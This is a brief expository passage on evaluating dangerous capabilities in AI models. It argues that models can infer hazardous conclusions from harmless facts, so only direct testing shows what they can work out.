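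A model can combine harmless facts into a dangerous conclusion that appears nowhere in its training data, so an inventory of dangerous knowledge would have to cover what the model can work out as well as the facts stored in its weights. Anthropic's test on virus shells showed something similar, since the models had not been trained for that task. So far, the only way to find out what a model can work out is to give it the problem and see how it does.
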